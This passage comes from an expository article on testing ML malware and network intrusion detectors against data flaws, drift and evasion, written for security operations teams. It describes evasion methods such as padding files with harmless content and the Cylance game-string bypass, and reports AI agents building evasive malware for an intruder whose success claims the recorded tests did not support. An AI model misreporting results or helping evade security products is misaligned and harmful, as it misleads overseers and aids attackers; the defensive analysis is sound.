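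The argument is stronger for network detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders have neither the model's gradients nor a normal way to query it. It considers simple changes made without feedback the most practical attack. But an attacker who can see the model's verdicts can search without gradients, so access to verdicts matters more to them than knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes such an attacker, who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best.

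### An intruder with a testing laboratory

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues quoted Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security vendor Sophos, on the cost of evading a model. He said that optimising an attack against the model cost less than engineering a tool that could produce many different attacks without an obvious common trait. Four years later, Sophos found an intruder who had used AI agents to do much of that engineering.

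Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* gives the technical account of an attacker's laboratory for testing malware, and the company's *AI Security 2026* (2026) adds some details. Analysts found the laboratory in May 2026 by tracing alerts from a machine registered under a customer's account. The attacker had set up separate virtual machines with endpoint products from Sophos and its rival CrowdStrike, and another with no endpoint protection for comparison. About a dozen agents, coordinated through a commercial coding assistant, extracted techniques from published security research, helped write and test malware, and recorded the results for the next attempt. A person reviewed their work. The operation produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 techniques, including ways to hide code in legitimate programs and make the attacker's traffic look like ordinary web requests.

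The trial and error Sophos describes fits the claim that attackers use simpler methods, but it also shows that simple methods need not be crude or uninformed. The attacker had query access to commercial products on their own machines and could keep revising the malware until it stopped triggering an alert. A SOC would underestimate this attacker if it took the fact that real attackers don't compute gradients to mean that they don't optimise.

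How well the malware worked is unclear. The agents reported many failures at first and almost universal success later, but Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support the later claim. Sophos could not explain the discrepancy, and neither account gives an independently checked success rate. Sophos says the agents cut weeks of work to days, but the weeks are its estimate of how long a human developer would have taken. It also linked the operator to ransomware and data theft. This shows that the threat was serious, but not how much the agents contributed.

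Sophos sells one of the products under attack, so it has reasons both to stress the danger and to doubt that the malware got past its software. Its descriptions also differ slightly. The report's opening letter lists a separate test machine for Microsoft's Windows Defender, but the case study does not. Neither account separates the products' trained models from their other defences, so the case cannot show how robust the models were. It also cannot show how common such laboratories are, since Sophos could examine this one only because the attacker left the framework on a device Sophos could access.

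### Two completed threat models

The Sophos case is most relevant to tools that attackers can obtain. As an example, a company might fill in the five entries as follows for two of its detectors.

| | File classifier in a commercial endpoint product | Network detector trained on the company's own traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run malware without an alert | Send stolen data out before anyone opens an alert |
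| Knowledge | Limited: published research on similar classifiers, but not the parameters or training data | Limited: the general method, but little about the company's normal traffic |
| Verdicts | An alert or no alert, soon after each test on the attacker's own copy | None directly; a blocked connection is an ambiguous clue |
| Control over inputs | The whole file, provided it still works | The size, timing and content of the attacker's own traffic |
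| Budget | Days or weeks of repeated testing, partly automated | A few attempts, each of which could expose the intrusion |

The company should expect malware that someone has already revised to evade the first tool. The second tool is more likely to face simple changes made without feedback. Some remedies lie outside both models. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a review of supposedly real-world attacks, argues that defenders can manage many of them with existing security measures. For the network detector, one such measure is to restrict who can read its alerts. An intruder who gains access to the SIEM can see the detector's verdicts, learn what normal traffic looks like and adjust the next transfer, in which case the entries in the right-hand column no longer hold.

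## Building a test that predicts performance on the live network

The two threat models describe the attacks the company faces, but not how often either detector will catch them. To estimate that, the company needs a recall and a false-positive rate that hold on its own network. Figures from vendors and research papers often don't hold there, because they come from stored data in which attacks are more common, more familiar or easier to pick out than they will be on the live network.

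### Four ways to inflate a score

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from the leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. They then asked the papers' authors for their view, and all 49 who replied accepted that at least one of the errors might affect their own work.

One error is to train on data from the future. Researchers commonly use ten-fold cross-validation, in which they shuffle their files, train on nine-tenths of them, test on the remaining tenth, and repeat until every tenth has served as the test. A classifier can therefore be trained on December's malware and tested on March's. Malware comes in families of similar variants, so training on one variant may be enough for the classifier to recognise many others. About 73% of the papers used future data or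 other information that a working detector would not have had. Choosing the threshold after looking at the test scores is a related error, since a SOC has to choose it before the events arrive.

A test set with an unrealistically high share of attacks inflates precision through the base-rate effect. In an example from Arp and colleagues, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of only about 50% when there are 100 harmless events for every attack. If half the events in the test set were attacks, the same detector's precision would be 99%.

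Labels are a third problem. Researchers often take them from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products, which do not always agree. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) counted an Android app as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew on, because including them could put a classifier at a disadvantage if its designers had drawn the line elsewhere. But those apps are probably harder to classify, and a SOC can't leave such cases out. Arp and colleagues, a team that includes three of the same people, later advised against removing uncertain items from test data.

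Finally, a classifier may learn to recognise where the samples in a dataset came from. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless apps from the Google Play store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. On this dataset, DREBIN, the Android classifier that Pierazzi and colleagues evaded, had a recall of 96%. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, its recall fell to 85%, and a second classifier's fell from 88% to 73%. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so the classifier had partly learned to distinguish between app stores.

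### Splitting the data by time

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

1. Every file in the training data must be older than every file in the test data.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious files must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier can separate them by age, for instance by noticing which apps use a newly released Android function.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match its share in the wild, which they put at about 10% for Android apps. The share in the training data may differ.

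The researchers tried the rules on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. In ten-fold cross-validation with 10% malware, DREBIN scored 0.91 and a second classifier, MaMaDroid, scored 0.83. When the researchers trained both on 2014 data and tested them on the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. With 90% malware in both the training and the test data, the time-ordered test still gave 0.94 and 0.96, so putting the data in time order was not enough by itself.

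Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, extended the work to 259,230 apps and four years of testing. DREBIN's F1 score was 0.85 in cross-validation and averaged 0.50 over the 48 later months. A neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.49. These averages depend heavily on how long the test runs without retraining. DREBIN averaged 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The early months are therefore most relevant to a SOC whose vendor updates the model every month. Kan and colleagues also found that performance decayed less for Windows and PDF files than for Android apps.

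*EMBER2024* supports the same conclusion. Its training files span 52 weeks and its test files the following 12. A standard classifier without special tuning had a recall of 94% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which suggests that three months of drift did little harm. New kinds of malware were harder to detect. The area under the precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.997 on the main test set. It fell to 0.899 for 75 malware families absent from the training data, and to 0.572 for files that every antivirus product had at first missed.

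Some of that fall occurs because the tests contain different proportions of malicious files. Half the files in the main test set are malicious, whereas the other two tests combine a few thousand malicious files with the same 303,000 harmless ones. The evasive files were also harder to detect, as measured by AUROC, which does not depend on these proportions. The chance that a random harmless file is ranked as more suspicious than a random malicious one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. The even split also raises precision in the main result. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, precision at the 1% false-positive rate would be about 9%.

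### Faulty traffic data and unfamiliar networks

Public data for network detectors has further problems. Much of the research relies on CIC-IDS2017, which *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) describes as five days of ordinary traffic and simulated attacks from July 2017. The dataset summarises traffic as flows, each a record of one exchange between two machines. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen) documented errors in how software had built and labelled these flows. A survey, *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), also reports duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps and outdated attack tools. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the criticism to the dataset's 2018 successor.

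Researchers have released repaired versions of CIC-IDS2017, but scores reported on the dataset can still come from quite different tests. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that researchers interpret the dataset differently and that some ignore whole types of attack.

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, began with a repaired version of the dataset and still removed 18% of the flows because they were exact duplicates or had identical measurements but conflicting labels. Duplicates inflate a score when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data. Zaro then trained four detectors and set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. With a random split, the detectors caught 99.9% to 100% of attack flows. With a time-ordered split, three of them caught 96.2% to 99.8%, and their false-positive rates rose to between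 1.4% and 1.6%.

The loss was far greater when Zaro removed one family of attacks, such as port scans, from the training data and tested the detectors on that family. On average, the best detector caught 76% of the unfamiliar flows and the others caught 40%, 26% and 23%. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because this is one person's preprint based on six attack families from a laboratory, one of which had only 32 test flows per run. But the models, network and threshold were the same in both tests, so the unfamiliar attacks are the likely cause of the difference.

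Moving a detector to another network changes many things at once, including the ordinary traffic, the software that builds the records and the mix of attacks. Zaro cites earlier research that found large drops in performance after such a move. The size and cause of the drop probably vary from one pair of networks to another, so a vendor's result from one customer can't replace a measurement on the next customer's network.

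### Can machine learning find new attacks at all?

Sommer and Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), argued that anomaly detection is difficult for reasons beyond bad data. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector is supposed to find attacks unlike any it has seen. Network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are frequent and mostly harmless. Even when a detector correctly reports something unusual, the analyst still has to work out what it means, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap.

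Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from autoencoders, did well in testing, but its result does little to answer Sommer and Paxson because almost any method would have detected the attack. Kitsune caught 87% of the malicious traffic in a simulated botnet infection with no false alarms. Arp and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that flagged ten-second windows with unusually high or low packet counts. The rule caught 99.6%, also with no false alarms. The recording covers 119 minutes on a small network, and the harmless traffic seems to stop when the attack begins.

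Zaro's experiment gives them partial support. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not make up for the poor results on unfamiliar attacks. But a detector that catches 76% of flows from unfamiliar families does find some new attacks. Zaro also cites a study by Sarhan and colleagues, whose detectors caught most unseen types of attack but failed on certain groups that differed markedly from the training examples. So it is too strong to conclude that machine learning can't find new attacks, but a SOC can't assume that a detector that found one new attack will find the next.

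Sommer and Paxson advised giving a detector a narrow task rather than abandoning the method. The SANS Institute's DNS monitor is a good example, since it watches a single port where ordinary traffic is fairly uniform. Arp and colleagues concluded from the same argument that researchers should deploy a detector where they can, because real traffic exposes problems that laboratory tests miss. A SOC can deploy a detector in three stages, beginning with the cheapest.

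### Replaying stored telemetry

In the first stage, the company runs the detector on its own past telemetry in chronological order. With six months of records, it might train the detector on the first four months, set the threshold on the fifth and test once on the sixth. If the detector arrives already trained, only telemetry recorded after the vendor's last training date provides a fair test, so the company has to ask for that date.

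In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) describe a similar procedure for *EMBER2024*. They fix every setting before testing, then work through the test files in weekly batches. They set the threshold to give 95% recall on earlier data. A SOC should instead fix the false-positive rate at a level its analysts can handle and measure the resulting recall.

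The labels need time to become stable. *EMBER2024* rechecked each file on VirusTotal at least 90 days after it first appeared, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilise. Last week's telemetry is therefore a poor source of harmless examples. If the company still can't tell whether an event was an attack, it should keep the event and calculate the results twice, once counting it as an attack and once as harmless. It should also run its existing rules, and one very simple rule such as counting packets, on the same records. If the simple rule does as well as the new product, either the product adds little or the test is too easy.

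A replay is also the safest place to introduce deliberate faults. The company can run the same month again with the faults added and compare the alerts from the two runs.

| Fault | How to create it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Missing logs | Delete the records of two of the twelve directory servers | Lost detections, and a warning that a source has gone quiet |
| Incomplete records | Cut each network flow off after its first few packets | Scores that shift although the traffic is the same |
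| Changed format | Rebuild the flows with different software, or rename a field | Different alerts from identical traffic |
| Software update | Update the product or a library it depends on; separately, add records from a newly installed program | Changed scores for unchanged files; a burst of false alarms |

If attacks are equally likely to involve any of the twelve servers, and each leaves traces on only one, losing the data from two of them cuts a recall of 90% to 75%. The detector may give no sign of this. A tool that treats an empty field as a zero can keep scoring events as normal, and to the analysts it looks as if there is little suspicious activity that day.

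The other faults also have precedents. *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection* (2024) examines how models perform on partial flows, which are all a detector has when it must raise an alarm before an exchange has finished. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) rebuilds public datasets from the original traffic with different software to study how much the choice of software matters. Updates caused problems for *EMBER*, whose earlier versions measured files with code that depended on old releases of a software library. Those releases became so hard to install that the developers switched to another library.

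### Simulating attacks, and how many to run

Six months of telemetry may contain only a handful of confirmed attacks, too few to measure recall. In the second stage, authorised testers therefore attack the company's own network, within agreed limits. Arp and colleagues accept simulation where ethics rule out a real attack, but their examples show how it can go wrong. An attack that produces far more traffic than everything else on the network, as in the botnet recording, is too easy to find. If every attack comes from the same test laptop, a detector may learn to flag that laptop. The testers should work at an intruder's pace during normal business and vary the machines, accounts and hours. The company should decide beforehand what counts as a detection, such as an alert that reaches an analyst before the testers copy any data.

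Suppose the detector catches all of 100 simulated attacks. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If it misses a share *m* of attacks, and the attacks are independent, the probability of no misses in *n* attacks is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 100, this is about 3%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attacks.

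| Independent attacks, all caught | Highest miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss in 100 raises the limit to 4.7%.

Independence is the weak point. If the testers run 100 variants of one attack and the detector recognises something they all share, it will catch all 100 for the same reason, and the test has in effect tried one attack. The formula for *n* = 1 allows a miss rate of 95%. Most tests fall somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent trials as

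*n* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *k* is the number of variants in each family and *ρ* measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ten families of ten variants with *ρ* = 0.8 are worth about 12 independent attacks, so catching all 100 would still allow a miss rate of roughly 22%. A test without misses gives no way to estimate *ρ*, and the cautious course is to count families. That makes ten attacks and a limit of 26%.

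Zaro's study shows how misleading variants can be. The study originally planned to use altered copies of known attacks as a substitute for new ones. Even under the strongest of the moderate alterations, the detectors caught at least 90.9% of the altered copies, but they caught as little as 23% of the families they had not seen. Large datasets have the same weakness. In *EMBER2024*, 12 families account for 34% of the malicious files, and *EMBER2024* removes near-duplicates only within each week. The testers will learn more from ten different kinds of attack than from another ninety versions of the first. Even then, the calculation covers only attacks like those they tried, and a real intruder may use a different kind.

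The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To support a false-positive rate of 0.002%, the limit in the earlier capacity example, a test needs about 150,000 independent harmless events without a false alarm. Zaro used 40,000 harmless flows per run, which could at best have supported a rate of 0.0075%. The illustrative company produces 150,000 events in about 22 minutes, but it needs to collect them over more days because those 22 minutes contain no nightly backup, month-end accounts or software update.

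### A silent trial beside the current tools

The third stage provides them. The detector runs on live telemetry for at least a month, alongside the existing tools. It records its alerts but takes no action and does not send them to the analysts, because seeing them would influence how the analysts judge the other tools' alerts. Someone else has to read the recorded alerts every day, since the detector may be the only tool that detects a real intrusion.

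A silent trial mainly measures workload. If the replay predicted 207 false alarms a day and the rate then rose by 60%, as it did for two of Zaro's detectors on later traffic, there would be about 330 a day. The twelve analysts in the capacity example would leave about 120 alerts a day unread. The company would have to raise the threshold and repeat the replay to see how much recall falls.

The trial can't measure recall directly, because nobody knows about the attacks that every tool missed. It can show which confirmed attacks only the new detector caught and which only the current tools caught. Reviewing a random sample of events just below the threshold gives some idea of what the detector is missing there. The company should keep the scores and recalculate the results a few months later, when it may have discovered intrusions that looked harmless during the trial.

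The company should also save the telemetry from the simulated attacks. All these results apply to one version of the detector, and the vendor may replace that version within weeks. If the company adds the recordings to the replay, it can check each new version against the same attacks before it goes live, without asking the testers to repeat the simulations.

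## Testing file and network detectors against evasion

Replaying recorded attacks shows only whether a new version of a detector still catches what the old one caught. To measure what happens when an attacker keeps changing an attack until the detector misses it, testers have to make such changes themselves. They first need to know which changes leave the attack working.

### How harmless content changes a file's score

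A static classifier calculates its numerical features without running the file. The EMBER features, which many Windows classifiers use, describe the file's headers, its sections (the blocks that hold code and data), the system functions it calls, and statistics about its bytes and readable text. A common model for these features is the gradient-boosted decision tree, which combines hundreds of small trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether more than 30% of the bytes are zeros, and outputs a small positive or negative number. The model adds up these numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

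The calculation includes every byte in the file, whether or not Windows uses it. Suppose 40% of a 100 KB malicious program consists of zeros. If the attacker appends 100 KB of English text, the share falls to 20%, which changes the result of every decision-tree test with a 30% threshold. The program behaves as before because Windows doesn't load data after the last section. Attackers can also rewrite obsolete header fields or insert sections that the program never uses. Content copied from harmless programs works well because it shifts many features at once towards values typical of harmless files.

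Other classifiers are neural networks that read a file's raw bytes instead of a list of features. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models of both kinds, all trained on the same Windows files. A tree model on EMBER features had an F1 score of 0.99 at a false-positive rate of 1%, which implies a recall of about 99% on the test set. MalConv, a network that reads up to two million bytes, did equally well. The researchers then altered programs, with changes ranging from a rewritten header to megabytes of added content, and averaged the share each model still caught across all attack sizes. The tree model scored 0.80 and MalConv 0.18, a difference that the test on unaltered files had not shown.

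Even the tree model is vulnerable to evasion. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used a suite of attack tools to build two collections of altered malware, and 98% of one and 92% of the other evaded an EMBER classifier. No single figure describes how robust this type of classifier is. These rates probably differ from the *EXE-Bench* average because the two studies used different tools, samples and thresholds, and because that average includes very small changes.

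### The Cylance bypass

The best-known case of such an attack on a commercial product dates from July 2019. Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, analysed the neural network in Cylance's antivirus product and found a strong bias towards one video game. When the researchers added text strings from the game's main program to the end of a malicious file, the product usually classified the file as harmless. The method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to the researchers' results quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

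Other estimates were lower. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official vulnerability notice, puts the reported success rate at about 85%, and Cylance's own tests found 50%. The notice concludes that the attack took little effort either way. An unskilled attacker could apply it to any malicious program they had without rewriting it.

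*Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that Skylight published its findings without informing Cylance first. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal but released a patch within three days. It added checks for manipulated features to the software that reads the file, trained the model to detect when a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop these particular strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find. It also thought attackers could almost certainly still evade the model by manipulating the remaining features, and advised customers to add a separate layer of detection, such as scanning at the mail server.

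The bias may have come from an attempt to reduce false alarms. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had allowlisted some of the game's files, perhaps because the product would otherwise have flagged them. An ordinary allowlist identifies a file by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, so malware can't match it. Cylance's model seems to have recognised the game by text that anyone could copy. A SOC should identify exempted programs by their hash or the publisher's digital signature, never by a feature of their content. Testers can check a product for the same flaw by adding content from exempted programs to known malware and seeing whether the score falls.

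### What an attacker can change in network traffic

Network detectors typically measure how long a connection lasts, how many packets go in each direction, how large they are and how much time passes between them. An attacker can pad packets, split a transfer into pieces or slow it down. Unlike adding bytes to a file, these changes make the attack slower or less effective. If a detector flags any machine that uploads more than 2 GB a day, an intruder who wants to steal 100 GB without an alert needs at least 50 days, during which someone may discover the intrusion in another way. An attacker who slows password guessing from ten attempts a second to one a minute gets 1,440 guesses a day instead of 864,000. A flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server stops working if it shrinks by much. The test should record how much speed or effectiveness the attacker loses, along with the recall, because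 a detector that forces an attacker to slow down is useful even when it raises no alert.

The attacker also controls only part of what the sensor measures. The computer at the other end of the connection determines when and how it replies, the network adds delays, and the operating system may merge or split the data a program sends. Tests differ in how many of these effects they include.

- In a test on simulated features, the tester edits the numbers in stored flow records. This is a feature-space attack, which is cheap but can only point to a possible weakness.
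- In a rebuilt recording, the tester changes the packets themselves and runs the sensor's own software over them. The features then agree with one another, although the other computer in the recording can't react to the changes.
- In a test with real traffic, two machines carry out the altered attack and the tester checks that it succeeded, for instance that the stolen file arrived intact.

Estimating how often attackers would evade the tool requires a test with real traffic. The notice on Cylance mentions some evidence that models remain relatively easy to deceive despite the structure of network traffic, but it gives no figures. The experiments on defences described below all used files, so their percentages do not apply to network detectors. A company that relies on a network detector therefore has more reason to run its own test.

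### An evasion test in seven steps

1. Fix the version of the detector and its threshold, and measure the false-positive rate there. Many experiments use 1%, but a SOC should use the rate that its analysts can handle. The choice affects evasion too, because a higher threshold leaves the attacker less far to push the score down.
2. Measure recall on unaltered attacks.
3. Choose several attackers with increasing knowledge, from one who adds content blindly to one who has a copy of the model.
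4. Give each attacker a budget of queries, added content and time. *EXE-Bench* allowed 500 queries per file. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, stopped each attack after 60 seconds, so some files that the detector still caught might have got past it later. Both limits are low for a product that criminals can test on their own machines, as the intruder whom Sophos discovered did.
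5. Check that every altered sample still works. For a file, this means running the original and the altered version in isolation and comparing what they do. Samples that no longer work do not count as evasions.
6. Count an attack as missed if any of the methods within the budget got it past the detector. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, did this for each file, since a real attacker needs only one method to work.
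7. Report recall separately for each budget.

The third step matters because results from a single attack can mislead. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested Android malware detectors against five attackers, each of whom could add up to 100 fragments of code from harmless apps. The results below are for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as DREBIN.

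| Attacker's method | What the attacker knows | Detected malware that evaded |
|---|---|---|
| Add random fragments | Nothing about the detector | 49.5% |
| Add random fragments that change a feature | The features | 76.8% |
| Guided search | The features and the score | 30.2% |
| Add random fragments, keep those that lower the score | The features and the score | 99.4% |
| Add the most effective fragment each time | The whole model | 100% |

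The guided search did worse than blind additions, although it had access to the score. A tester who used only the guided search would have concluded that DeepDrebin withstands most attacks. The fifth step is limited because Herzog and colleagues used feature changes calculated in advance for each fragment instead of building and running every altered app. They describe the result as a stress test.

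Researchers often report the evasion rate, which counts only attacks that the detector caught to begin with. Multiplying gives the figure that a SOC needs:

recall under attack = clean recall × (1 − evasion rate)

For example, suppose a detector catches 180 of 200 malicious files, a recall of 90%. If attackers can get 18 of those 180 past it with 10 queries per file, 72 with 100 and 144 with 1,000, recall falls to 81%, 54% and 18%. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) similarly reports attack success for each number of changed features.

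Recall on the altered files should also be reported separately. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) uses a test set of both original malware and altered copies. In the example, if each file had one altered copy at the largest budget, the combined recall would be 54%, which is not the actual recall for either group.

### Four defences

The following experiments show what the main defences achieve, with an undefended classifier for comparison.

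| Defence | Experiment | Without an attack | Under attack | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | *EXE-Bench*, tree model | Recall about 99% | 80% caught, averaged over attack sizes | 1% |
| Adversarial training | Gimenez and colleagues, tree models | AUROC 0.98 | About 95% of detected files still caught | Not fixed |
| Score that cannot fall | Herzog and colleagues, MalSets | F1 0.38 | F1 0.38; no detected app evaded | Not fixed |
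| Smoothing by deletion | *EXE-Bench*, neural network | F1 0.98 | 61% caught, averaged over attack sizes | Not fixed |
| Static and behavioural detection | Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, fastest version | Recall about 96% | Behavioural stage caught almost no altered files that reached it | About 1% |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the defences because the measures and datasets differ too much. A SOC should ask a vendor for clean recall, recall under attack and the false-positive rate, all from the same test at the same threshold.

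### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own classifier, label the altered malware as malicious and retrain the classifier with these examples included. This requires no new type of model, but developers must produce the examples again whenever the model or the attacks change. The method also doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that the examples don't cover.

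Gimenez and colleagues trained their models on 1,033 altered examples, then ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. A gradient-boosted tree model resisted all eight attacks on 75% of the files before this training and about 95% afterwards, while its AUROC stayed at 0.98. However, AUROC can hide a loss of detection at the low false-positive rates that a SOC needs. The attacks also came from a single software package, so the experiment gives little indication of how the models would fare against a different method.

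Retraining on attacks that reach a live detector has a similar effect. In another of their experiments, Herzog and colleagues altered all new malware each month, labelled the 400 apps the detector was least sure about, and updated the detector with them. This cut the success rate of an attacker with full knowledge of one neural network from 100% to 26%, but the same attacker still evaded DREBIN every time. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the model. The method also creates a risk of poisoning, because attackers can supply some of the training data.

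### Classifiers whose score cannot fall

If attackers mostly add content, a defender can build a classifier whose score never goes down when they do. Mathematicians call such a function monotone. For a file with features *S* and any added features *A*, the score *f* must satisfy

*f*(*S* ∪ *A*) ≥ *f*(*S*)

An ordinary model breaks this rule because it adds evidence up. If a program's most suspicious feature contributes 5 points and each harmless feature subtracts 1, six harmless additions bring the total to −1. MalSets, Herzog and colleagues' detector, takes the highest value instead, so the result stays at 5 or higher whatever the attacker adds. It does this for 200 separate types of evidence, then combines the 200 maximums using only weights of zero or more, so no addition can lower the final score.

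Monotonicity has to hold at every step from the file to the score. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer of DeepDrebin, an attacker with full knowledge still evaded it every time. Gimenez and colleagues point out that the features must be monotone too. The share of zeros in a file is not monotone, because adding text reduces it. A monotone neural network on EMBER features resisted attack on only 71.5% of files, compared with 82% for an unrestricted one.

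The drawback is that a monotone classifier can't treat harmless features as evidence that a program is safe. A remote-control tool for administrators may do everything that a piece of spyware does and differ only in its additional features, which the classifier can't use to clear it. Without an attack, MalSets had an F1 score of 0.38, while the same design without the monotone restriction reached 0.48. Under the five attacks, MalSets stayed at 0.38 and the unrestricted version fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. The better choice for a SOC depends on how much of the malware it faces has been altered to evade detection.

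Other monotone detectors lost more, between 23% and 65% of their F1 score, partly because they used only a fixed list of 10,000 features. With that list, 32% of the malware had no feature that would let a monotone detector score it above some harmless app. MalSets reduced this share to 3% by reading every feature as text, including names that first appeared after training.

The guarantee holds however much content an attacker adds, even if the attacker knows the whole model. It doesn't hold if the attacker removes suspicious features or hides them, for instance by compressing or encrypting the program so that a static classifier can examine only the wrapper. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible but don't test them.

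A SOC may get much of the benefit of a monotone model without using one, by choosing features that are hard to change. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 such features by hand, including the number of sections and of imported functions. With these features, an ordinary random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, resisted all attacks on 98.5% of files and had an AUROC of 0.95. No attack evaded the monotone tree model, but its AUROC was only 0.76.

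### Certificates from smoothing and deletion

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change of a stated kind and size will alter the verdict on a particular file. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many randomly damaged copies of the file and takes the majority verdict.

Suppose each copy loses 97% of its bytes at random, and the classifier labels 95% of the copies malicious. If an attacker inserts *k* bytes, a fraction 0.97^*k* of the copies will lose all of them and look just like copies of the original. At least 0.95 × 0.97^*k* of the copies will therefore still be labelled malicious. This is more than half for any *k* up to 21, so inserting 21 bytes or fewer can't change the majority verdict, wherever the attacker puts them. Deleting 99% of the bytes raises the limit to 63, provided the classifier can still recognise 95% of the copies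 as malicious from the 1% that remains. In practice the software estimates these shares from a limited number of copies, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

Another method avoids the randomness by splitting the file into chunks, classifying each one, and taking a majority vote. If 15 of 20 chunks are classified as malicious, an attacker who appends content needs ten harmless chunks to force a tie. With 32 KB chunks, the majority therefore holds when up to nine full chunks, or 288 KB, are added at the end. But content inserted near the beginning may shift the boundaries of all later chunks and change every vote, so the certificate has to specify where the changes occur as well as how large they are.

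These limits are a serious weakness for malware detection. Certificates of this kind come from image recognition, where an attacker wants the altered picture to look the same. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, as Gimenez and colleagues note, so a malware author can add a megabyte as easily as 20 bytes. A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so if the classifier misses a malicious file, it will also miss slightly altered versions. Each certificate applies to one version of the model, so the vendor has to recalculate it after each update.

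*EXE-Bench* reports discouraging results. One neural network caught an average of 79% of altered files without smoothing and 61% with random deletion. Random deletion raised its F1 score from 0.97 to 0.98 but increased the time per file from about 0.02 seconds to about 3 seconds. Certified methods helped some weaker networks. One caught 1% of altered files in its original form and 19% in a version that voted on chunks of each file. The researchers could not set the certified models to a false-positive rate of 1%, because changing the threshold might have invalidated the certificates. They also lacked the computing power to attack these models directly, so they used files altered to fool other models. A direct attack would probably have lowered the detection rates.

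### Combining static and behavioural detection

Extra bytes that never run don't change what a program does. A behavioural detector runs the program in an isolated environment and judges its actions, such as the files it opens and the servers it contacts. Malware can evade this by staying inactive when it recognises the environment, or by waiting until the time limit has passed.

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues combined three stages in one system. The first compares a file with known malicious patterns and a list of known harmless files. A static tree model then scores the remaining files, and a neural network classifies programs from a record of their simulated behaviour. Simulating a program takes about eight seconds, so the faster versions of the system skip this third stage when the static score is very high or very low. The fastest version classifies files scoring below about 0.04 as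 harmless and those above about 0.96 as malicious, and simulates only the files in between.

This version caught about 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, but the shortcut made it easier to evade. An attacker who pushes a file's static score below 0.04 avoids the behavioural stage. The developers had also trained that stage only on the uncertain files, 3,373 records instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the altered files that reached it. The slowest version sent every file that the static model had not flagged to behavioural analysis, and was the most robust against nearly all the attackers. It needed at least four seconds per file on average. A company with 100,000 new files a day would need more than 110 hours of processing daily, or five machines running around the clock. Under attack, an intermediate version's recall was less than ten percentage points below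 that of the slowest version.

The attacks could also slow the system down, because altered files that got past the first two stages triggered the computationally intensive simulation. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues suggest that an attacker might do this deliberately to overload the system. They did not test attacks on the behavioural stage itself or attacks optimised against the whole system, and they expect either would make the system look less robust.

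### Attacks designed for the defence

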